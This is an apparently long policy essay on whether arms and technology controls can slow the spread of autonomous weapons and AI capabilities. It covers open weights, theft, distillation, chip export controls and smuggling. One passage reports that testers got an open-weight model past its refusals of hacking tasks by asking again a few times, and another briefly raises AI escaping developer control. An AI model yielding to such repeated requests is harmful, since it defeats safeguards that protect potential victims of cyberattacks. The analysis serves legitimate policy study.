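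Visible weapons are also easier to limit than biological ones, which Soviet scientists could develop unseen in laboratories. In 1922 five naval powers agreed to restrict the size of their fleets. Their treaty did not provide for inspections, perhaps because each could watch the others build battleships. The limits lasted 14 years before Japan let them expire.

High cost helps by reducing the number of governments that have to agree, as it did with nuclear missiles in the Cold War.

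Scharre and Lamberth add a clear rule to these. Treaties of 1930 and 1936 allowed submarines to attack merchant ships only after giving a warning and seeing to the crew's safety. But submarines had to surface to do this, and merchant ships could then ram them or shoot at them. Germany ordered its submarines to follow the rules on the day Britain declared war in 1939, but relaxed the order within weeks. The United States began unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor. Scharre and Lamberth conclude that a complete ban, such as "no gas", is easier to keep to than a rule that permits a weapon only in some circumstances.

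These features don't explain everything. Silkworm eggs are small and easy to hide, and silk was very valuable, yet China's monopoly lasted for centuries.

Such cases may be a misleading guide because the ones we know about are the ones that became famous. People remember the silk monopoly because it lasted so long, while trade secrets that leaked within a year are forgotten. Failed controls become famous when the technology turns out to be important, as with machinery and submarines. The most successful secrets may leave little trace. For example, the Byzantines guarded the recipe for Greek fire, an incendiary weapon, so well that historians still don't know it.

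Longer lists of cases help only partly. Scharre and Lamberth include many obscure attempts, but governments are more likely to attempt a ban when they expect it to work or don't much want the weapon. The list therefore probably makes control look easier than it would be for a weapon picked at random. Scharre and Lamberth also say that states compete in military technology without any limits most of the time. The cases show that nuclear weapons are not the only technology with long-lasting limits, but their success rate can't be applied to the next technology.

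### Autonomous weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human deciding on each attack. A person switches it on, and it then responds to what its sensors detect. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out that many military drones are not autonomous, because a human operator chooses the targets, and that some autonomous weapons don't use AI.

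In *Assessing Autonomous Weapons as a Proliferation Risk* (2024), Paul O'Neill and two colleagues at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a defence institute in London, call the proliferation of these weapons inevitable because the underlying technology is available and some users would benefit from it. But they divide the weapons into three tiers that differ greatly in who is likely to get them.

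| Tier | What it is | Likelihood of spread | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum viable product | A home-made system with commercial parts | Highest, including to armed groups | Small for a single weapon, larger in great numbers |
| Military off-the-shelf | A finished system that a buyer can order, such as some air defences | High, though price limits it | Larger, especially in great numbers |
| Boutique | A very expensive system for a specific task, such as attacking part of an enemy's strategic defences | Currently low beyond the wealthiest states | Most destabilising |

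So "inevitable" applies best to the cheapest and least powerful systems. O'Neill and colleagues add that a weapon spreads only if it gives its users an advantage over what they already have. In 2024 they thought advanced conventional weapons still had an edge over autonomous ones in many areas, including the two lower tiers, though they expected this might change. They make a good case that someone else will have autonomous weapons, but only a partial case that most actors who want them will get them.

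The top and bottom tiers fit the theory that complicated designs are hard to copy. Someone who builds a simple system can buy a working drone, a camera and a small computer, test them separately and try again after a crash. A boutique system has to get past a particular enemy's defences, so many parts must work together, and a full test may be impossible before a war. The task also gets harder whenever the enemy improves those defences. But O'Neill and colleagues put more weight on cost than on complexity, and the two are hard to separate. The theory helps least with the middle tier, because customers can buy a complicated weapon from a willing manufacturer instead of copying it.

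Unreliable weapons can still be dangerous if they are cheap. Suppose a home-made drone hits its target one time in ten. An attacker with a single drone will probably fail, but one with 20 has an 88% chance of at least one hit if the failures are independent. (If the same jamming signal can stop all 20, the extra drones help much less.)

### The spread of armed drones

Export controls have had limited success with drones. Under the Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987, supplier countries, 35 by 2022, agreed to restrict exports of technology for missiles and unmanned aircraft that could carry nuclear weapons. Scharre and Lamberth say that the rapid spread of drones has significantly strained this arrangement, while the nuclear treaty did much better because bombs are hard to build. They think such regimes can at best slow a technology's spread, and that the delay depends on how easily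 outsiders can make the technology themselves or adapt a commercial version. In 2016 and 2017, for example, Islamic State fighters in Iraq adapted commercial quadcopters to drop small explosives.

People flew those drones by remote control, so their spread is not yet the spread of autonomous weapons. But it gives many people the hardware, and making the drones autonomous may mostly require software.

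Nobody outside the armies involved knows how often they have let weapons attack autonomously. Russia has used the KUB-BLA, and reportedly the Lancet-3, in Ukraine. Both are loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they attack. The National Interest's *Is It Too Late to Stop the Spread of Autonomous Weapons?* notes that both can apparently operate autonomously but may not have done so, and that some analysts doubt whether the KUB-BLA has the necessary AI. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026), activists say that drones able to strike on their own have been used in some conflicts, but they haven't been widely deployed. Anews adds that public information often doesn't establish how involved humans were in a particular attack.

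### The UN talks

Governments have discussed limits on autonomous weapons for more than a decade, mainly within the CCW, the convention that produced the ban on blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 parties and decides by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement.

The News International's *128 countries agree on framework for global rules on autonomous weapons* (2026) reported that the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) accepted a non-binding framework for possible rules in September 2026. In October, 163 states supported a UN resolution calling for negotiations. Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, then proposed that the CCW's review conference start negotiations in November.

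The conference agreed only to develop "an instrument" by 2028, without deciding whether it would be binding. The Express Tribune's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) reports that around 100 countries wanted binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the result a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The Red Cross called the result a missed opportunity.

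Ukraine is one of the countries that depend most on drones. According to the Ukrainian news site LB.ua, it was still among the states that supported a protocol setting limits or would have accepted one.

Supporters of a treaty could leave the CCW and negotiate among themselves, as campaigners against landmines did. In 1995 only 14 countries at a CCW conference supported a ban on anti-personnel mines. Canada then invited willing governments to negotiate separately, and 122 of them signed a treaty in 1997. By 2022 its members had destroyed or removed more than 53 million mines. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states moved to leave because of the threat from Russia. A treaty on autonomous weapons without the main military powers could reduce the number of countries that have them but would do little about the most advanced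 weapons.

### Restricting uses rather than the technology

Scharre and Lamberth accept much of the case for inevitability. They compare AI to electricity or the internal combustion engine, and think a pledge of "no AI" in war would be as unworkable as a pledge of "no industrialization" would have been in the late nineteenth century. But governments of that period did ban some specific industrial products, and a few of those bans held. Armies have mostly kept to the 1899 ban on bullets that expand inside the body, although hunters and police forces use them routinely. Scharre and Lamberth therefore think states may be able to restrict particular military uses of AI even though the technology will be widely available.

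This is a good reply to the claim that all limits are pointless once a technology has spread. It is harder to apply to autonomous weapons than to bullets or lasers, because the forbidden feature may be invisible. A missile that chooses its own targets can look identical to one that doesn't, and a government could install new software after an inspection.

Scharre and Lamberth suggest limiting something that outsiders can see. If governments feared swarms of small autonomous drones that attack people, they could ban all small armed drones, whatever software they run. Cold War treaties did this with missiles, banning whole classes because nobody could easily check which ones carried nuclear warheads. But armies would also have to give up remotely piloted drones, and Scharre and Lamberth observe that weapons already in wide use tend to be hard to control. Armies fighting with drones today therefore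 have strong reasons to refuse such a ban, even though it would be the easiest rule to verify.

The proposals before the UN differ in how closely they resemble controls that have worked. The Red Cross wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. A ban on targeting people would be a clear rule, like the ban on blinding lasers, but harder to verify. Restrictions on when and where an army may use the other systems look more like the rules for submarine warfare.

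The three tiers would also need different limits. Few governments can build boutique systems, so few would have to agree, but those governments have the most to lose by giving the systems up. A treaty cannot stop someone from assembling a crude weapon in a workshop. It could restrict sales of middle-tier weapons, which are the main way those weapons reach armies and armed groups that could not build them themselves.

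## How AI capabilities spread and what limits do to each route

Someone who wants the abilities of a leading AI model can get them in several ways, and a rule that blocks one may do nothing about the rest. They can download the model's weights or steal them. They can train their own model on its answers, which researchers call distillation. They can train a model independently, which gets cheaper every year. They can also rent the model itself or the chips to train one.

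| Route | What the new user gets | What they still need | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released weights | An exact copy of a finished model | Chips to run it | The developer's decision not to release |
| Stolen weights | The same | Chips to run it, and a way past the developer's security | Cyber security |
| Distillation | An imitation of a model's behaviour | The model's answers, a model to train, some compute | Monitoring and blocking of accounts |
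| Independent training | A new model with similar abilities | Researchers, data and a lot of compute | Chip export controls |
| Rented chips | Computing power without the hardware | Researchers and data | Licences and customer checks |
| Rented model | Answers, but no copy | An account | Refusals, monitoring, bans and staged release |

### Copying a finished model

Training a leading model is a complicated engineering project. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) point out in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* that a developer with plenty of compute may still fail to produce a powerful model, because the work also takes talented researchers. Design complexity therefore makes training hard to imitate, much as it makes a stealth fighter hard to imitate, but a computer can copy the finished weights exactly.

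The new holder still needs chips to run the model. In August 2025, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models from a year or less before (*Open-weight models*).

A developer that releases weights also gives up most of its means of preventing misuse. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that the developer can no longer monitor users, ban them or withdraw the model. The developer can train the model to refuse dangerous requests, but people who have the weights can often undo this training easily. When the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, the testers didn't need to undo its training, because it complied after they asked again a few times.

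Open-weight models can already be used to develop cyberattacks. Firefox's developers publish security fixes before users receive the update. In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, had turned such fixes into working attacks on six releases of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. Open weights help defenders too. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, the AI company Hugging Face used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems.

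The obvious limit is for developers to keep their weights private. Barring theft, this prevents a single model from spreading, but it contains a capability only if every developer that has reached it does the same. If five companies can train a model with that capability and four keep theirs private, the fifth can still make it available to everyone by publishing its weights. Governments have done little to close this gap. The Next Web reports that a voluntary White House framework for reviewing cyber risks covers certain closed models but apparently no open ones.

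Theft would be faster than any other route, because a thief gets the developer's newest model. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. The developer's own security limits this route, but its effect is very hard to measure because successful thieves have strong reasons to keep the theft secret. A stolen model falls behind as the developer trains better ones, but if it was dangerous when stolen, it remains dangerous.

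### How far open-weight models lag

Several organisations have measured how long it takes for open-weight models to match the best closed ones.

| Measurement | Abilities tested | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General | 4 months |
| AISI, most of 2025 | Cyber | 6 to 10 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Cyber | 6 to 7 months |

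Epoch AI's general figures come from an index that combines many tests. In May 2026 the average gap was eight points, which Epoch AI compares to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *The Epoch Brief* (2026) says the lag had widened slightly since October 2025. AISI found that the lag in cyber abilities had narrowed. Epoch AI's cyber figure from October 2026 is at the upper end of AISI's range. Because the tests differ, these numbers don't show whether the lag is growing or shrinking.

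AISI's range comes from two kinds of test. In the first, models tried 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. The second was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert around 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got only as far as a closed model released almost seven months before it. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. The simulated networks also had no defenders.

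AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from these results. It also says they don't predict whether open-weight models will match the unusually large jump in cyber ability made in April 2026 by two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Later evidence suggests this jump is harder to match. AISI tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model that beat GLM-5.2, with its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kimi K3 was still far behind the leading American models at attacking software, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. CAISI had earlier judged that GLM-5.2 was also significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

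The real lag may be longer than the general figures suggest. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that the gap is almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers can't see in advance, as on public ones. That would turn four months into nearly eight. But it notes that the outside companies hosting open models for these tests may run them badly, which would exaggerate the gap. The newsletter Interconnects adds that standard tests give models very simple tools rather than the coding programs they learned to use.

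Even doubled, the lag is very short compared with the four years that the Soviet Union needed to match the American bomb.

### Training on another model's answers

In distillation, a developer collects answers from a strong model, the "teacher", and trains a weaker one, the "student", to produce similar answers. This copies all or part of the teacher's behaviour without copying its weights.

Distillation can save a lot of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities but needed only 3% of the compute. DistilBERT was tiny by current standards, and the same ratio may not hold for a model like GPT-6 Astra. Still, the example shows why a company with much less compute than its rivals might stay close behind them.

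A student model learns only from the answers its developer collected. If the teacher model refuses to explain how to attack a browser, the student gets few examples of it. This may be one reason Kimi K3 did comparatively badly at cyber attacks, and The Decoder also suggests distillation as a possible explanation. An equally plausible explanation is that the hardest cyber tasks need more compute, or training methods that Kimi K3's developer, Moonshot AI, doesn't have.

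Keeping the weights private does not stop distillation, which trains a new model on the answers the developer sells. The developer can ban accounts that ask suspiciously many questions, but an imitator can spread the questions over many accounts, and a legitimate business may also ask millions. The developer could stop selling access, but it would lose that income. I don't think anyone outside the companies can say how much these measures slow imitators down, since neither developers nor imitators have much reason to publish the figures.

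### The falling cost of training

Independent training also gets easier each year. According to Pilz and colleagues, training a program to recognise 93% of the images in a standard collection cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Some of the saving comes from cheaper chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that computing power per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.3 each year. A larger share of the saving comes from better software, meaning algorithms and data that achieve the same result with fewer calculations.

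Researchers disagree widely about how fast software improves.

| Source | Yearly fall in the compute needed for a given capability |
|---|---|
| A 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, covering 2012 to 2023 | About 3 times |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Median of about 10 times, with estimates from 2 to 400 |
| Epoch AI newsletter | Best guess 10 times, probably between 2 and 50 |
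| MIRI | 16 to 60 times |

The figures differ partly because they measure different things. Ho and colleagues looked only at pre-training, the first and longest phase of training. The highest figures come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns to halt the development of superhuman AI. Its *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later phases of training. For each level of capability, the author took the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and drew a line through them to see how quickly the compute needed fell.

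The median of these lines is 16 times a year. An average using weights that the author calls subjective is almost four times as high, at 60. The author expects about 20 times over the following year, with an 80% chance that the figure falls between 2 and 200. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used a similar method and called it "quite unreliable" because there are so few models to compare. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the narrowest range in the table.

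The Epoch newsletter explains why better data may be hard to get. Companies often don't disclose how much compute they used. Developers may also tune their models to do well on popular tests, which makes progress look faster than it is. An earlier estimate by the same author assumed that all laboratories have equally good software at any given time. A critic calculated that without this assumption, the true rate of progress could be up to nine times slower.

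The newsletter also reports that some improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In one experiment, the transformer, the design behind current language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design in a small run and 26 times as efficient in a run thirty times larger. If most improvements are like this, the estimates overstate how much progress has helped developers with small budgets. But it is also plausible, according to the newsletter, that most of the gains come from better data, in which case anyone who obtains the data may benefit.

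### How much time a smaller budget buys

If a capability costs $1 billion to train today and the cost falls by a factor of *g* every year, it will cost $1 billion ÷ gᵗ after *t* years. The cost will reach $10 million, a hundredth of the original, after log(100) ÷ log(*g*) years. If a government halves what a rival can spend, the rival has to wait another log(2) ÷ log(*g*) years for the cost to halve.

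| Yearly fall in cost | Time until $1 billion becomes $10 million | Delay from halving a rival's budget | Delay from cutting it by 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6.6 years | 12 months | 3.3 years |
| 3 times | 4.2 years | 7.6 months | 2.1 years |
| 10 times | 2 years | 3.6 months | 1 year |
| 60 times | 1.1 years | 2 months | 7 months |

If software progress cuts costs by a factor of 3 each year, a control that halves a rival's budget delays the rival by about seven and a half months. If costs fall by a factor of 10 each year, the delay is less than four months. The uncertainty about software progress therefore affects the delay more than fairly large differences in how strict the controls are. For example, cutting the budget by 90% when costs fall by a factor of 60 each year causes a slightly shorter delay than halving it when they fall by a factor of 3.

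The delay is the same for rich and poor rivals, but it starts from different dates. At the slower rate, a company that can already spend $500 million is only 7.6 months from the $1 billion capability, while a group with $10 million is more than four years from it. Controls can therefore do little to keep a capability from large companies for long, but small groups may be unable to train it themselves for several years. They can still download it if a larger company releases the weights.

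### Cheaper training also helps the leaders

Pilz and colleagues describe two effects of falling costs. The "access effect" is that more people can afford a given level of performance. The "performance effect" is that everyone, including the companies that spend most, gets more performance for the same money.

In the example above, with costs falling tenfold a year, a follower with $10 million can, after two years, train a model that cost $1 billion at the start. By then, a leader that still spends $1 billion can train a model that would have cost $100 billion at the start. The follower stays two years behind as long as neither changes its budget.

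Leaders have raised their budgets. Pilz and colleagues report that investment in training compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says the compute used for the largest models has grown about fivefold a year. If the leader in the example triples its spending every year, the follower is two years behind when it first matches the original model. Two years after that, it is more than two and a half years behind.

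Leading AI developers also keep their methods secret. OpenAI published the details of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz and colleagues think that knowledge of these methods now spreads mainly when employees change jobs. Britain once tried to forbid a similar movement of mechanics.

Both effects weaken when a task has a ceiling. Programs have recognised more than 99% of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a company gains almost nothing by spending more, and everyone else has had time to catch up. This matters for dangerous capabilities because a better model can't always offset the danger from weaker ones. It may help a leader find and fix software flaws before others use weaker models to exploit them. But if a certain level of skill is enough to help someone make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere doesn't make the weaker one safe. Pilz and colleagues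 also warn that some dangerous tools never needed much compute. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins, used about a thousandth as much compute as GPT-3, and similar tools might help design biological weapons.

The model predicts a long lag for a follower with a small budget, but open-weight models trail by only a few months. One reason is that the companies that make them have larger budgets than that. Another may be distillation (training a model to imitate a stronger one), which the prediction leaves out. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, used about an eleventh of the training compute of GPT-5, which came out less than six months earlier and scored about the same. That would be a faster gain in efficiency than MIRI's highest estimate. Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, so part of the difference may be an error, but distillation could also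 account for some of it.

### Chip export controls

The main attempt to limit independent training is American control over the sale of advanced chips to China. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips* compares the rules to the US tax code in their complexity. These were the main changes:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | The United States restricts sales of advanced chips to China |
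| October 2023 | It tightens the limits and extends them to Chinese-owned companies in other countries |
| January 2025 | The Biden administration announces a worldwide licence requirement |
| May 2025 | The Trump administration says it will not enforce that requirement |
| January 2026 | Officials begin to consider sales of some advanced chips to China case by case |
| November 2026 | A new rule requires licences for five more countries and restricts rented access |

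Before January 2026, US officials' default was to refuse licences to export advanced AI chips to China, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The policy change that month covered Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but not its best. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* links the change to President Trump's announcement that the US government would take 25% of the revenue from these sales.

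Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that since 2022 about 72% of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch expects Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei can't buy foreign memory chips.

The controls probably explain a good part of this difference, but not all of it. American companies have also invested much more, and China's government restricted imports of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, after the US government had allowed its export again. As with nuclear weapons, nobody can observe what China would have bought without the controls.

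The four-month lag is short given that Chinese companies produce most of the leading open-weight models and China has only about a seventh as much compute as the United States. This is possible partly because a single training run uses a small share of a country's chips. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. An H100, Nvidia's best-known AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ a second. At 40% of that capacity, 10,000 H100s would have finished the training in about 17 days.

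That figure leaves out failed runs and experiments, which can use a lot of compute. Serving a model to hundreds of millions of people takes even more. Chip controls therefore probably limit how much a country can do with AI, and how many new methods its companies can try, more than they limit those companies' ability to reproduce a capability developed elsewhere.

### Smuggled chips

Chips are physical goods, so smugglers have to buy, move and sell them. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses this to estimate the size of the trade from both the buying and the selling side. It measures the trade in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips with the same computing power.

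Two methods were used to estimate how many AI chips had been smuggled into China. The first was based on supply-side cases from indictments and news reports, with the total reduced to allow for false allegations and increased to allow for undiscovered smuggling. The second multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the likely sales of each. The first method gave a central estimate of about 530,000 H100-equivalents through the end of 2025, and the second about 700,000. The combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

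This range is wide mainly because no one knows how much smuggling goes undetected. Suppose 200,000 chips from the known cases reached China. The total would be 250,000 if investigators had discovered 80% of the trade, but two million if they had discovered only 10%. Earlier estimates by CNAS and the newsletter ChinaTalk were somewhat lower but overlap with Epoch's. The overlap is weak confirmation, because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch borrowed part of the CNAS method.

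Two suspected channels account for about nine-tenths of the computing power in the supply-side cases. In one, American prosecutors charged three people connected with the server manufacturer Super Micro over a scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of technology to China. The other involves Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore that authorities have been investigating for over two years. If the allegations are true, the trade had large hubs, and closing them could reduce it a great deal. But large schemes are easier to discover, so the cases may overrepresent them. In 2024 journalists found between 70 and 100 sellers of restricted chips in China, many of them small.

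Chinese customs recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysian customs recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* describes the difference as consistent with smuggling, though customs records often disagree for innocent reasons.

Epoch's central estimate is that smuggled chips provided about a third of China's AI compute but only about 3% of the world's. Many chips therefore got past the controls, but the controls still kept most chips out of China. If perfect enforcement had cut a Chinese developer's compute by a third, the formula above gives an extra delay of about four months if costs fall threefold a year, or two months if they fall tenfold. This is a rough guide at best, because the developer could have given its most important model a larger share of the remaining chips.

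Licences may now matter more than smuggling. The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* (2026) reports that American companies received approval to sell about 880,000 of their less advanced chips to Chinese buyers. Reuters dates these approvals to the six months from December 2025 to May 2026. Epoch's central estimate is that 466,000 chips were smuggled in the two years before that. The approved chips may not all have been delivered, and many of the smuggled chips were more powerful. But a government that approves sales on this scale has chosen to relax the limit, so the resulting spread isn't evidence that chips can't be controlled.

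### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company can train a model without bringing chips into China by renting them in a data centre in another country and using them over the internet. In Johor, a Malaysian state next to Singapore, Chinese technology companies lease about 65% of the data-centre capacity, according to an S&P Global report cited by the Korea Times. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes chips rented this way because American rules generally allowed it.

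Reuters attributes some of this growth to a gap in the rules. In May 2025, days before the worldwide licence requirement was due to take effect, the Trump administration said it would not enforce it. It issued a replacement only in November 2026. During those eighteen months, companies in Singapore and similar countries could buy advanced chips without a licence and rent them to Chinese customers. According to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Clarifies That License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*, American officials confirmed in May 2026 that companies with a Chinese parent still needed a licence wherever they were.

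The new rule requires overseas data centres that serve customers in countries such as China, Russia and Iran to identify who is using the chips. Sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need extra licences. It is too early to tell whether this works. A customer can hide behind a company registered elsewhere, as smugglers already do. But a data centre can immediately cut off a customer it finds suspicious, which is impossible once the chips themselves have reached Shenzhen.

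Nvidia has built software that can show which country a chip is in. It opposed a bill to make location checks compulsory, but at the end of November 2026 it said it would require some AI data centres outside the United States to use a tracking tool.

### Renting a model, and staged release

Renting out a model leaves its developer with the most control, because the weights never leave the developer's servers. The developer can refuse requests, watch for misuse, ban users and repair safeguards when somebody gets around them. It can also withdraw the model, which is useful because some dangerous capabilities may be discovered only after many people have used it, as Pilz and colleagues point out.

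In a staged release, the developer starts with a small group of users and may add others later. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra this way in September 2026. It announced that a limited set of organisations would get the model first and that paying ChatGPT users would get it in the following days. Axios reported that OpenAI would limit the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers.

A few days between groups is hardly enough time to fix the world's software. The more important stage is probably the last one, in which the public gets a model that refuses certain requests and only selected users get one that doesn't. AISI describes the lag of open-weight models behind closed ones as preparation time for defenders who can use the best closed systems. With a lag of four to seven months, defenders who got a model like Mythos Preview in April 2026 could expect to have until between August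 and November to prepare. Kimi K3's poor results suggest that they may have had longer.

The developer controls access only to its own model. If another company releases the weights of a similar model, or someone steals the developer's weights, people the developer refused can get the capability elsewhere. Any customer could also collect the model's answers to train another model, a method called distillation, so giving fewer customers access at first may slow imitators as well as attackers.

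### Chips, weights and uranium

Compared with the fissile material in a nuclear weapon, chips are a fairly close parallel and weights are almost the opposite.

| | Highly enriched uranium | AI chips | Model weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount needed | About 25 kg of uranium-235 for one bomb | Roughly 10,000 for a few weeks to train a model like Kimi K2.5, and far fewer to run it | One file |
| Can the holder copy it? | No | No | Yes, exactly and at almost no cost |
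| Legal trade | Very little, under close supervision | Millions of chips a year | Free downloads of open-weight models |
| Can outsiders find it? | Often, if inspectors have access | Large data centres are visible, but their customers are not | Hardly ever |
| Can governments recover it? | Yes, if the holder cooperates | Yes, in principle | Not once people have downloaded it |
| Does the amount needed fall? | Slowly | Quickly | It is always one file, but smaller models catch up |

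Like uranium plants, chip factories are expensive and few, and a smuggler can sell each chip only once. Chips are in one way easier to control than enriched uranium, because they wear out and newer ones soon outperform them, while enriched uranium keeps for centuries. Epoch AI finds that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. At that rate, a country that kept buying the same amount of computing power would go from 10% of new sales to under 2% in two years.

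Officials can treat almost any unexplained shipment of highly enriched uranium as suspicious, but thousands of companies buy AI chips for ordinary reasons. A chip inspector has to work out which of many similar data centres is running a forbidden calculation, using the same machines that run permitted ones.

The amount of uranium a bomb needs also changes very little, so a stock that was enough for ten bombs in 2025 will still be enough for about ten in 2035. By contrast, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* calculates that if software improves threefold a year, a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 would have needed only about 1,000 in 2024. Inspectors who watched only data centres above a fixed size would soon miss the capability they were meant to catch. To keep up, they would have to lower the threshold every year and inspect more and more owners, including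 many who never train a dangerous model.

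## Whether expected spread is a reason for or against limits on AI

Suppose that whatever the best AI models can do, smaller companies can do some months later, and private individuals a year or two after that. People who agree about this still recommend nearly opposite policies:

- Drop the limits and compete, or publish the models for everyone.
- Accept limits that delay spread, and use the time to prepare for it.
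- Keep a few very dangerous abilities away from terrorists and criminals.
- Stop developers from creating such abilities in the first place.

Much of the disagreement is about which danger matters most. A government that fears falling behind a rival loses something whenever it accepts a limit that the rival does not. A government that fears terrorists cares about when a particular ability becomes cheap enough for them to acquire. Someone who fears that an AI system could escape its developer's control has less reason to care how many developers there are, because one developer may be enough for that to happen.

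### Compete or open up

Barnett and colleagues at Mechanize think the order of inventions is largely fixed. They argue that AI could in principle do any task, so a country that refused it would soon fall far behind the rest of the world. On this view, restraint mainly changes who builds the technology. They also count delay as a loss, because they expect enormous benefits from automating all work, including medical cures that could greatly lengthen billions of lives.

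Inevitability is a weaker reason to speed up full automation than it seems, because the recommendation depends on the claim that automation will turn out well, which needs its own defence. If automation were going to turn out badly, its inevitability would be no reason to hurry. People pay a great deal to postpone death, even though it is inevitable. Drago adds that calling an outcome inevitable conveniently frees the people who bring it about from blame.

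Barnett and colleagues' closest historical parallel is encryption software. In the 1990s the US government classed strong encryption as a munition and promoted a chip with a built-in way for officials to read messages. These efforts collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet, much as model weights spread now. But Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, attribute the end of the restrictions to court rulings and executive action. The software's spread may therefore not have been the only reason they ended. The case also doesn't show how long the restrictions could have delayed that spread if the courts had upheld them, and even five years would be a very long delay in AI.

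An essay in AI Frontiers makes a milder case against limits. It describes the nuclear regime as an export cartel, which works only while its members control something that nobody else can get. A few companies in Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and the United States now dominate the production of advanced chips, but export controls give everyone else a reason to develop substitutes. The essay acknowledges that controls provide "a window of time" before competitors catch up. It recommends relying instead on bodies that set standards for widely available technology, such as the US Food and Drug Administration and the International Civil Aviation Organization.

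Standards work well on organisations that need approval. An airline follows aviation rules because it wants to land at foreign airports, but a criminal with a downloaded model doesn't need anyone's permission. According to the essay, AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves, while even a crude nuclear bomb transforms a country's position. That is true of AI in general, but a particular skill, such as guiding a novice through making a pathogen, can still make little difference until it reaches a threshold.

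A better argument for openness is that defenders can use the same tools as attackers. For years, anyone has been able to download fuzzers, programs that feed software odd inputs until a crash reveals a flaw. They find flaws on a scale no human could match. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that fuzzers became mainly defensive tools, partly because a company can test its own software more thoroughly than an outsider can.

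When computer worms and similar attacks were new, fifteen-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites and search engines. Openness helped computer security only after defenders had caught up. It may help much less against a disease, because a whole population can't be protected by sending out an update, as computers can.

### Use the delay to prepare

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI-policy researcher Helen Toner distinguishes policies that target the frontier, meaning the most capable models at any given time, from those that target a fixed capability, such as being able to help a novice hack the power grid. Frontier models keep getting more expensive to train, so a rule aimed at them can concentrate on a few enormous data centres. But a fixed capability gets cheaper every year, so a rule meant to keep it from terrorists has to cover more and more people.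 Toner compares this to a world in which a small bomb needed less and less uranium. Ordinary soil contains traces of uranium, so inspectors would eventually have to watch anyone with a large enough garden.

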